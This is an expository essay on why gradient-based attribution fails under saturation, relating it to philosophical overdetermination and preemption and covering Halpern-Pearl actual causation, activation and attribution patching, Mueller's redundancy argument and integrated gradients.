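# Saturation in gradient-based attribution as a local form of overdetermination

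## Sufficient causes, but-for tests and gradients

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for working out which parts of a neural network, or of its input, contributed to an output. A gradient gives a slope for each number inside the network, which is the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Multiplying this slope by the size of the change being considered gives that part's score, called its attribution. These methods take little compute because they calculate all the slopes at once.

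When a network's output has levelled off, a condition called saturation, its gradients are close to zero. The scores these methods compute are then also close to zero, even for parts that contributed to the output. Philosophers and lawyers met a similar problem, called overdetermination, long before neural networks existed. If two causes operate together and each would have been enough to produce the effect alone, removing either one leaves the effect unchanged, so a test that requires a change identifies neither as a cause. The causal problem is the easier place to start because it needs no calculus.

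### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, each with enough force to break it alone, and the bottle shatters. Who broke it?

Under the usual first test of causation, which is counterfactual, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened without A. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. Applying it means changing one candidate cause, keeping the rest of the situation as it was, and seeing whether the effect changes. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's rock does. The test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, even though the bottle broke. Mueller (2024) calls this "an uncomfortable conclusion" in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which extends the puzzle to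 neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought symmetrical cases like this one made poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

If Suzy instead throws a little earlier than Billy, her rock shatters the bottle before his arrives. This is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and cuts off a second that would otherwise have produced it. The but-for test gives the same result as before, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without Suzy's throw. But in this case hardly anyone hesitates to say that Suzy, not Billy, broke the bottle. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl give a courtroom version in which fire A burns down a house shortly before fire B would have, and juries treat fire A as the cause of the damage.

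*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats overdetermination and preemption as the two archetypal cases that defeat a but-for test of one candidate at a time. When Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, the test misses both causes. When Suzy's rock hits first, the test misses her throw and correctly rules out Billy's, though more or less by luck. Asking instead whether a throw was enough to break the bottle would fix the first case, but would wrongly count Billy's throw as a cause in the second.

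All of this concerns actual causes, the things that caused a particular event. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year with the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer, which is about what tends to cause what. The question of which neurons produced one answer to one prompt is about actual causes, like the claim about David.

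### Testing a cause while other things stay fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. They started from the idea that an effect may not depend on its cause in the actual situation, yet depend on it once certain other variables are held fixed. If firefighters arrive after fire A reaches the house but before fire B does, the house burning down depends on fire A. But it also depends on fire B if nobody had lit fire A. The definition therefore needs a rule about which other variables may be fixed and at what values, and the three versions use different rules.

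They state it using a model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. In the bottle example, where Suzy throws first, the variables are ST and BT (Suzy throws, Billy throws), SH and BH (Suzy's rock hits, Billy's rock hits) and BS (the bottle shatters). Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

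BS = SH or BH

An intervention sets one variable by hand, overrides its equation, and lets everything downstream follow. The core clause of the definition then fits on one line:

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

This condition means that, in model M and background circumstances u, if we change the candidate cause X to another value x′ while holding the variables W at the values w, the effect φ does not occur. Two further clauses require that X and φ both happened and that X contains nothing superfluous. Without the last requirement, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. When W is empty, the condition is the but-for test, and Halpern shows that any single event that passes this test is a cause under all three versions.

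The 2001 and 2005 versions let w be values that the variables in W never actually had. To limit this, they add a sufficiency condition that requires the effect to return when X is restored to its actual value, even if other variables are also reset to their actual values. The 2015 version drops this condition and allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values.

Preemption gets the right verdict either way. Billy's rock did not hit, so we can hold BH at 0. If Suzy then doesn't throw, nothing hits the bottle and it survives, so her throw is a cause. To count Billy's throw as a cause in the same way, we would have to hold SH at 0. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a recent restatement of the modified definition, explains that this is not allowed because Suzy's rock did hit, so SH is 1.

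Overdetermination is where the versions part. Halpern's example is a forest fire, with lightning and an arsonist's match, either of them enough:

fire = max(lightning, match)

Under the earlier definitions, one can set the match to 0, contrary to fact. The fire then depends on the lightning alone, so the lightning is a cause, and the same argument makes the match a cause. Under the 2015 definition, one can freeze the match only at its actual value, 1, and the forest then burns with or without the lightning. Only changing both stops the fire, so the pair is the cause, and the lightning and the match are each *part of* a cause. The same analysis applies to two rocks that land together.

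Halpern concedes that one might prefer a definition that calls the lightning a cause outright, but the 2015 version does distinguish a fire that needed only one of the two from a fire that needed both, where each is a but-for cause in its own right. Usage has not settled. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026), which studies crashes of a simulated self-driving car, still describes each of two arsonists as an actual cause. Every version counts the lightning as a cause or part of one, which the but-for test does not, and a separate measure, degree of responsibility, grades how responsible it is for the fire.

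The better argument for the stricter rule concerns bystanders, which make no difference in the actual case but would have if something else had happened. Suppose Assassin has poison but decides not to use it. Bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in Victim's coffee, and Victim drinks it and lives. Under the earlier definitions the antidote caused Victim's survival, because it would have made the difference had there been poison. Most people find that absurd. The 2015 version doesn't allow the test to introduce poison that wasn't there, so the antidote is only part of a cause, jointly with Assassin's decision. Many components of a network do nothing on a given prompt but would matter if others had behaved differently, so a definition that counts bystanders as causes would count a great many of these components.

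The verdict depends on the model, which both men regard as a feature. If we add variables to the forest-fire model that record whether the fire came about by lightning only, by match only, or by both together, the lightning becomes a full cause even under the 2015 rule. "Match only" was actually 0, so we can hold it at 0, and then there is no fire without lightning. People can argue about which variables belong in a model of a forest fire or a broken bottle, but a neural network's variables and equations are already specified.

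### Activation patching

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a language model as a computational graph. The nodes are components, and an arrow runs from one component to another if the output of the first feeds directly into the second. The researcher chooses how large a component is. It may be a whole layer, an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or a single neuron at a single position. A component's activation is the number or list of numbers it computes on a given prompt.

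One could in principle apply the full Halpern-Pearl definition to a network, and *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the 2015 version for individual predictions. The obstacle is the search through sets of candidate causes and sets of variables to freeze. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025) point out in *Searching for Actual Causes* that identifying actual causes is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. Interpretability researchers mostly run the plain but-for test instead, one component at a time, and call it activation patching.

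Suzy either throws or doesn't, but a neuron always has some value, so it is unclear what the but-for test means by the neuron's absence. Activation patching replaces the neuron's value with one from another run. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and the researcher wants to know which components are responsible. The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component with its saved Louvre value, let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". They repeat this for every component of interest. The prompt that shows the behaviour and its run are called clean, and the other prompt and its run are called corrupted.

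Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one, M for the network and n for the component. L is a metric on the output, for instance the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". The effect of patching n is

I(n) = L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x))

where "do" marks the intervention. Suppose Rome leads Paris by 5 points in the clean run. If the lead drops to 1 when a certain head gets its Louvre value, that head has an effect of −4. If the lead stays at 5, the effect is zero and the head has failed the but-for test. This is the Halpern-Pearl line with the component as X, the borrowed activation as x′ and W left empty, except that the effect is now a matter of degree.

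"Keep the rest as it was" means that everything before and beside the component keeps its clean value. Later components are free to respond, just as Billy's rock is free to hit once Suzy's doesn't. Mueller interprets the "backup heads" found in language models as this kind of preemption, in which a previously idle attention head takes over the function of one that is disabled. As of 2024, he knew of no demonstrated case in a large language model of overdetermination proper, where several components are active at once and each is sufficient, though redundancy in general was common. A researcher can also make W non-empty by using path patching, in which the changed activation directly reaches only one chosen target component. This amounts to freezing other routes at their clean values, and *Causality Without Causal Models* recommends the same device for isolating causation along a path.

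Patching can run in either direction. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to find which ones break the behaviour, while denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation was necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it was sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results, especially where components are redundant. Noising is the but-for test used in law, since it starts with what happened and takes one thing away.

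The value that replaces the original is called the baseline, or reference. It can come from another prompt, but some researchers use zero or a component's average over a dataset, which risks putting the network in a state it never enters by itself. Mueller cites an example from Neel Nanda in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, a point the activations never occupy.

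What the test can find also depends on the baseline. Patching from the Louvre prompt picks out components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence picks out those that deal with the language. Some philosophers hold that everyday causal claims also depend on what the cause is contrasted with. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake rather than leaving empty-handed made her ill, but stealing it rather than paying for it did not. A patching score likewise has no meaning without a specified baseline.

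### Attribution patching

Each exact test requires a forward pass, one complete run of the network from prompt to output. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron once at every position in the prompt, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Testing every node would take 2.7 billion runs for one pair of prompts, and 270 billion for an average over a hundred pairs.

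Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces all of these runs with a linear estimate. Take one component, and let f(a) be the metric when its activation is a and the later layers recompute. Call the clean activation a, the corrupted one a′, and the difference between them δ = a′ − a. The exact effect of the patch is f(a + δ) − f(a). Taylor's theorem expands the first term around the clean value:

f(a + δ) = f(a) + δ·f′(a) + ½δ²·f″(a) + …

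Throw away everything after the slope, subtract f(a), and what remains is

I(n) ≈ δ·f′(a)

or, for an activation that is a list of numbers, the same product taken coordinate by coordinate and summed. The saving lies in f′(a). Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slope for every component in one sweep back from the output. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, one backward pass supplies the slopes, and every component then has its estimate. This is attribution patching, or AtP. Nanda's write-up does it in the denoising direction, with slopes from the corrupted run, while Kramár and colleagues mostly work with noising; the algebra is the same with the roles swapped.

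GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, which is about as much compute as four forward passes. This gives Nanda's figure of a 30,000-fold speedup. He admits the comparison is slightly unfair, since a sensible person would patch coarse chunks first and split up only those that matter.

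To see how good the estimate is, suppose the metric is a² + 3b, with clean activations a = 2 and b = 1. Its clean value is 7, and its slopes are 4 for a and 3 for b.

| Patch | Exact effect | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| b from 1 to 0 | −3 | −3 |
| a from 2 to 1.8 | −0.76 | −0.8 |
| a from 2 to 0 | −4 | −8 |
| a from 0 to 2 (roles swapped) | +4 | 0 |

The estimate is exact for b, which enters linearly. For a, it is close over a short distance but off by a factor of two over a long one. The last row uses the same two values of a as the row above it but takes the slope at a = 0, where the curve is flat, so the estimate misses the whole effect.

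*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) defines F(t) as the metric when only a fraction t of the patch is applied, so that the activation is a + tδ. Activation patching applies the whole patch and measures the exact effect, F(1) − F(0). The gradient estimate is F′(0), which extends the slope at t = 0 across the whole patch, so any error comes from changes in the slope along the way. Consistent with this, Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces such as the output of one head, but bad for large ones such as the residual stream, the running total that all the layers read from and add to.

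Of these errors, scores that are wrongly near zero matter much more than inflated ones. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by the size of their estimates, then run exact patching from the top of the list down. An inflated score wastes one forward pass, but a component whose score is wrongly near zero ends up at the bottom among millions of others, where nobody checks it. The formula easily produces such scores because it multiplies by the slope at the clean activation. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, when that slope is close to zero, the score is small however much the activation matters.

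## When a zero gradient signals redundancy and when it does not

A slope near zero can have several causes. The component may play no part in producing the output, it may contribute so much that slightly less would make no difference, or another component may be able to produce the same output without it. Attribution patching gives the component a near-zero score in all three cases, and exact patching can distinguish only some of them.

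### Flat regions

A function is saturated where it is flat, so that small changes to its input leave its output unchanged. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input. It uses a ReLU, a common building block of networks that outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) equals x for x up to 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. Moving x from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Since x is the only input, it must account for the whole rise. But the slope at 2 is zero, so x's gradient attribution is zero.

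Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to show that gradients violate a requirement they call sensitivity. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. This is very nearly the but-for test applied to attribution scores, since any feature that makes a difference when changed alone must get some credit. The rule doesn't cover features that make no difference when changed alone, as can happen in overdetermination.

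Gradients meet the converse requirement that a feature the function ignores gets a score of zero. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this point and adds that gradients fail sensitivity wherever the function is locally flat. A zero gradient therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant.

Smoother functions level off gradually. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At x = 10 its slope is about 0.000045, so the gradient estimate for setting x to 0 is a drop of 0.00045. The actual drop is 0.5, about a thousand times larger. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, raised this problem for recurrent networks, whose memory units use sigmoids as gates. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where a fully activated neuron can have a gradient near zero and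 still be critical to the output.

Some researchers apply the word "saturated" to part of a path instead of a point. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) use it for the part of the path from baseline to input where the output hardly changes. In the example above, that is the second half, from 1 to 2. The two usages agree at the input itself, where attribution patching measures the slope in the noising direction.

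### A but-for test with a very small change

The slope of f at a is the limit of this ratio as ε shrinks to zero:

[f(a) − f(a − ε)] / ε

The numerator in the gradient's definition is a but-for test. It measures how much the effect falls when the cause is reduced by ε and everything else is held fixed. Dividing by ε turns this into a rate. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that gradients use only "infinitesimal counterfactuals", and contrasts them with methods that turn a feature off completely. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the same distinction between local attribution, which concerns tiny changes around the actual input, and global attribution, which concerns a feature's effect relative to a baseline.

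Suppose that changing the cause by less than some margin m, in either direction, does not change the output. Then the numerator of the difference quotient is exactly zero for every ε smaller than m, so the slope is also zero. In causal terms, what remains of the cause after removing less than m is still sufficient for the output. For f at x = 2, the margin is 1.

Redundancy implies a zero gradient, but the converse is false. The slope of a² is zero at a = 0, yet any change to a changes the output. A gradient can also be zero because the inputs are too weak to produce any output, which is not redundancy. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2) at (0, 0), where the output and both slopes are 0 and stay 0 until x1 + x2 exceeds 2. Attribution patching can run into this kind of zero gradient in the denoising direction, because the slopes come from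 the corrupted run, where the activations that would restore the behaviour are missing.

When a zero gradient does come from having more than enough of a cause, philosophers call the situation quantitative overdetermination, which applies whenever a cause divides into distinct parts that would each have been sufficient. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, takes from J. L. Mackie the example of a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut when a somewhat lighter blow would have done so. Bernstein, in *Overdetermination Underdetermined*, gives a numerical example. Suzy throws a one-pound rock at a window that half a pound of rock is enough to break, so either half of her rock would have broken it.

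The same arithmetic applies to f at x = 2, where x supplies two units and one is enough for the full output. Removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0. In this sense saturation is a local form of overdetermination, in which the redundant causes are parts of a single cause.

Saturation is not quite the same as overdetermination, though. At x = 1.5 the slope is also zero, because x is 0.5 more than needed. But 1.5 can't be divided into two parts of at least 1 each, so by Schaffer's definition there is a surplus but no overdetermination. Overdetermination also requires that each part would have been enough without the rest, and a zero slope is not evidence of that. If we remove 0.01 from x = 2, the output stays at 1, but 0.01 alone would give an output of only 0.01. If we divide all of x into 200 pieces of that size, each piece fails the but-for test, although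 x as a whole passes it.

### Two sufficient inputs

The units in x = 2 become separate causes if we give each its own input. The result is the capped sum:

min(1, x1 + x2)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) contains a diagram of a small network that computes this function, f(x1 + x2). At (1, 1) the total is 2, and the output stays at 1 as long as the total stays above 1, so both slopes are zero. Setting either input to 0 does not change the output, because the other input is enough by itself to keep it at 1. The output falls only when both are set to 0.

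Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem saturation and present it as a failure of both gradient-based methods and methods that perturb one input and rerun the network. It resembles the philosophers' example of Suzy and Billy, in which either child's rock alone would break the bottle.

The second function, the smooth OR, has no flat stretch with a sharp edge:

x1 + x2 − x1·x2

If either input is 1, the output is 1. The slope for x1 is 1 − x2, which is how far x2 is from being sufficient on its own. At (1, 1) each input is sufficient on its own, so both slopes are zero. Removing x1 leaves 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the output again does not change.

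With x2 fixed, the smooth OR is a straight line in x1, so the gradient estimate for removing x1 is always exact. At (0.9, 0.9), for instance, the slope is 0.1 and the estimated effect of setting x1 to 0 is −0.09. The output does fall by that much, from 0.99 to 0.9. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) criticize many gradient methods for giving only a first-order approximation of the ideal attribution, and sometimes a poor one. That criticism applies to f but not to the smooth OR, where the approximation is perfect and the exact test gives zero whenever the gradient is zero.

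Both functions are standard ways of extending "or" to truth values between 0 and 1, and people who train networks on logical rules have studied their gradients. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) calculates that a capped sum of n inputs between 0 and 1 has a nonzero gradient for a fraction 1/n! of the possible input combinations. That is half of them for two inputs and less than one percent for five. So the more causes feed into a capped sum, the less we can learn about any of them from its gradient.

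### Four cases

An input's gradient can be zero or nonzero, and removing the input may or may not change the output. All four combinations occur. Each row of this table sets one input to 0 and leaves any other input unchanged.

| Function and input | Input removed | Slope | Gradient estimate of removal | Exact effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | x | 0 | 0 | −1 |
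| Capped sum at (1, 1) | x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.99) | x1 | 1 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Plain sum x1 + x2 at (1, 1) | x1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the gradient incorrectly predicts the effect of removal, and a single exact patch would expose the error. This case has only one candidate cause, with nothing that could have replaced it, so saturation is not sufficient for overdetermination between components.

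With the capped sum, an exact patch of x1 also gives an effect of zero, so a better estimate of the single-component effect would not help. Any method that gives x1 credit here must measure something other than the effect of removing it. Integrated gradients, for example, gives x1 credit by adding up slopes along a path from a baseline.

The max function has the opposite problem. A small change in the larger input, x1, changes the output by the same amount, so its slope is 1. But if we remove x1, the output falls only to 0.99, the value of x2. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* calls functions like this single-passing because at most one input has a nonzero derivative. The gradient assigns everything to x1 and nothing to x2, though the two are almost interchangeable and their scores would swap if x2 rose to 1.01.

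This could be seen as preemption, with the larger input shutting out the smaller. The plain sum avoids this problem if the effect of interest is whether the total exceeds 0.5. At (1, 1), either input is enough and neither has priority, yet the slope of the total is 1 for both. Something similar can easily happen in a language model. If two attention heads each add a point to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris", and any positive lead produces "Rome", then the answer is overdetermined even though the lead is not saturated, so overdetermination doesn't require saturation either. Researchers have good reason to measure the lead, because the answer itself, treated as a number that jumps from 0 to 1, would have a slope of zero almost everywhere.

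Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports what may be the same pattern in trained networks. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to sort lists of numbers and compared the size of each component's gradient with the accuracy lost on removing it. Some components had large gradients, but removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points each. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye suggests that they compensate for one another, so that each has a strong gradient and none is indispensable.

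The ratio of 14 slightly overstates the redundancy, since removing several components would do more damage than removing one even if their effects simply added up. Results also varied widely between training runs, with losses from joint removal ranging from 10 to 73 points. Ye took gradients with respect to the components' weights, whereas attribution patching takes them with respect to activations. Even so, a search for redundant components limited to those with small gradients would have missed these.

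### Mueller's argument

Mueller's case against testing components one at a time does not depend on gradients at all. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Causal methods in interpretability count a component as a cause if changing it changes the output.
2. If several components are each sufficient for an effect, changing any one of them changes the output little or not at all.
3. Neural networks often contain components like these.
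4. These methods therefore miss causes, and they miss redundant ones systematically.

The first premise describes activation patching and related methods, and few researchers would dispute it. For the second, Mueller imagines two neurons, A1 and A2, that both drive a third, B. B's activation follows a logistic curve, which is a smooth version of the capped sum. Either neuron alone brings B close to full activation, and the two together bring it only slightly higher because B is already on the curve's upper plateau.

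Suppose B is the sigmoid of 8·A1 + 8·A2 − 4, where each neuron is off (0) or on (1). B is 0.018 with both off, 0.982 with one on, and 0.99999 with both on. From the state with both on, switching off one neuron lowers B by 0.018, while switching off both lowers it by 0.98. The gradient estimate of the drop from switching off one neuron is about 0.00005, so a gradient filter would rank these neurons even lower than exact patching does.

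The two neurons may do different jobs. In another of Mueller's examples, A1 detects geography terms, A2 detects political terms, and B predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of prompts containing both kinds of term, each neuron can make the other look unnecessary. More varied prompts would distinguish them, so he recommends diverse data.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) later proved a version of the second premise for idealised circuits made of logic gates. Noising cannot recover a complete OR gate, and denoising cannot recover a complete AND gate. The proof does not establish how often OR gates occur in real models.

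The third premise addresses this, and the argument depends mostly on it. Mueller points out that a layer with n neurons supplies n simultaneous causes, some of which are likely to have similar effects downstream. He also cites studies that found redundancy in pretrained networks, even for abstract phenomena such as syntactic agreement, and notes that engineers can prune a model or distil it into a smaller one without losing much performance.

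The pruning evidence is weaker than it looks. If removing a component doesn't hurt performance, another component may have been able to take over its role, or the removed component may never have done anything useful. Removing that component alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

Mueller thinks the rock-throwing example feels contrived because simultaneous redundant causes are rare outside neural networks. Schaffer would disagree, since he argues that overdetermination doesn't require a conspiracy or a cosmic coincidence. He observes that the eastern and western halves of a single large rock overdetermine the breaking of a window, and that this involves no coincidence because physical forces hold the halves together. Neurons in one layer are somewhat similar, since they all receive the same input and so will often be active together.

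If the premises hold, recall is reduced, meaning that a method finds a smaller share of the real causes. Mueller concludes that recall is probably much lower than researchers expect, and that nobody knows how many components are missing or what kinds they are.

He extends the argument to backup heads and other cases of preemption. He says that ordinary ablation (disabling a component) finds the main component but misses the backup. That is true only if the backup compensates partially. If it takes over completely, disabling the main component also changes nothing, just as the bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw. Preemption may still be the easier problem, as he says, because a researcher can disable the components already found and see which new ones begin to matter. With true overdetermination, there is no obvious place to start.

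### Objections and a concession

Mueller considers the objection that losing some recall is acceptable when there are so many possible combinations of components. He replies that a network may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. The missed causes would then be a biased sample, and the resulting account of the network would underrepresent some kinds of feature. He gives no example of such a kind, so this bias is possible but not demonstrated. Even so, the objection holds only if the loss is small or harmless, and a researcher cannot establish either by looking only at the components the method found.

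The other objection is that the puzzle depends on treating effects as things that either happen or don't. Networks have continuous outputs, so a component can have a small effect instead of none. Lewis moved in this direction in 2000, when he came to treat causation as influence on how an effect occurs as well as whether it occurs.

Schaffer recounts a similar, older argument about the two rocks. In 1979 the philosopher Martin Bunzl held that overdetermination is impossible, because each rock alters exactly how the window shatters. Each is then necessary for that precise shattering, so the two are joint causes. Bernstein attributes the disagreement to how finely we individuate the effect. If any difference in force makes it a different shattering, the rocks are joint causes, but if a harder and a softer shattering count as the same event, the rocks overdetermine it. Similarly, the two attention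 heads that each add a point to the lead of "Rome" are joint causes of a lead of exactly two points, but they overdetermine the answer "Rome".

Schaffer replies to Bunzl that such a fine standard counts far too many things as causes. A hound baying in the distance makes a minute difference to exactly how a murder takes place, so it would count as one of the murder's causes. Interpretability researchers face the same problem, since a great many components slightly affect a continuous output. They deal with it by keeping only the components whose effects exceed a threshold.

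Mueller answers the objection by noting that once a researcher applies a threshold, the result is again a list of causes and non-causes, and redundant components are likely to end up among the non-causes. He adds that even without a threshold, components that all push B to about the same value remain hard to recover one at a time. The sigmoid example supports this, because a component with an effect of 0.018 could easily rank below many that matter less, even though its effect is not zero. Continuity does avoid the problem in the plain sum, where each input keeps its full effect regardless of the other's value.

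How much this matters in practice depends on whether real components behave more like the capped sum or the plain sum. Mueller conceded that he knew of no demonstrated case of overdetermination proper in a large language model, and he gave a reason to expect few. When several components promote the same effect, their contributions generally add up, so each has a measurable effect of its own and a search that tests one component at a time can find it. He could not say in which settings the search would fail.

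*Representation in large language models* (2025), which cites Mueller's paper, is less cautious and describes "causal overdetermination, or redundancy" as ubiquitous in both biological and artificial neural networks. That phrase conflates two things. Redundancy in the loose sense, where a network can work without some of its parts, is well documented, but it does not show that two active components were each sufficient for a particular output. Ye's sorting networks come closer to showing this, since the same components matter little alone and a great deal together, but they are small models trained from scratch on a single task.

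## Integrated gradients: adding up credit along a path

A function can rise steeply between the baseline and the input but be flat at the input itself. The earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises until x = 1 and is flat at x = 2. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients (IG), which measures the slope at points along the path from the baseline to the input and adds up the results. IG can therefore give credit to an input even when the slope at its final value is zero.

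### The formula

Write x for the input, x′ for the baseline and F for the network's output. All the inputs start at their baseline values and move to their actual values together, in a straight line, so that after a fraction t of the way they are at x′ + t(x − x′). The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

where ∂ᵢF is the slope of F with respect to input i. The integral is the average of that slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels. Attribution patching multiplies the same kind of distance by the slope at one end of the line.

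In the example, x goes from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. (Walker and colleagues give the answer as 2 when they repeat this example, but that is more credit than there is output to account for.)

Nobody solves the integral exactly for a real network. Researchers take the average slope over m evenly spaced points instead:

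IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂ᵢF(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

Each point requires one gradient computation. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, so the attribution in the example is 0, the same as with the plain gradient. Five points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral, though a highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

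### Why the attributions add up

Let g(t) be the output after a fraction t of the way. By the chain rule, g changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance:

g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 turns the left side into F(x) − F(x′) and each term on the right into one input feature's attribution. The attributions therefore sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

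Completeness gives IG the sensitivity that plain gradients lack. A feature with the same value in the baseline and the actual input gets zero credit, because it doesn't change along the path. If only one feature differs, it must therefore get credit for the whole difference in the model's output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the argument needs both steps, because a complete method could still give the credit to a feature that never changed.

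Completeness also lets a researcher read scores as shares of a total. In one network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46 percent of the score and all other pairs −3 percent. Completeness also provides a check on the approximation. If the attributions don't add up to the output difference, m is too small, although the check misses errors that cancel out.

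The method's second property is implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Training can reach the same function with different weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues did not want the attributions to depend on which weights it reached. IG has this property because a gradient depends only on the function.

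The original proof assumed that F is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets it, yet rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. Their corrected proof assumes that F's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, which holds for common networks, and that F has a slope at almost every point on the line itself.

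That last condition fails for max(x1, x2), the function in Halpern's forest fire example, where the inputs are lightning and the match. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) notes that the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the crease where the two inputs are equal. The slopes don't exist there, so the attributions are undefined.

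Software will return an answer anyway. If a network computes the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, and the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, as is usual, then x2 gets all the credit and x1 gets none. Swapping the inputs in the formula leaves the function unchanged but gives x1 all the credit. So implementation invariance can fail in practice for two perfectly redundant causes. Replacing ReLU with a slightly smoothed version, which has a defined slope at zero, gives each input 1/2.

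### Is it the only method with these properties?

Sundararajan and colleagues took much of their theory from economics, where the same formula divides costs among customers. F is then the total cost of meeting the customers' demands, and each attribution is one customer's share. They took from that literature the claim that path methods, which add up slopes along some route from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy four axioms: completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and dummy. Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks to equal the same weighted sum of each network's attributions. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any input that the function doesn't depend on. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs alike.

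Both claims turned out to be wrong. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the first problem to the borrowed theorem, which assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody's bill is negative. A network's output can fall as an input rises, and attributions can be negative. Without the theorem's assumptions, the four axioms also allow paths on which an input reverses direction, which the theorem excludes. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get a negative score if moving inputs towards their actual values never lowers the output.

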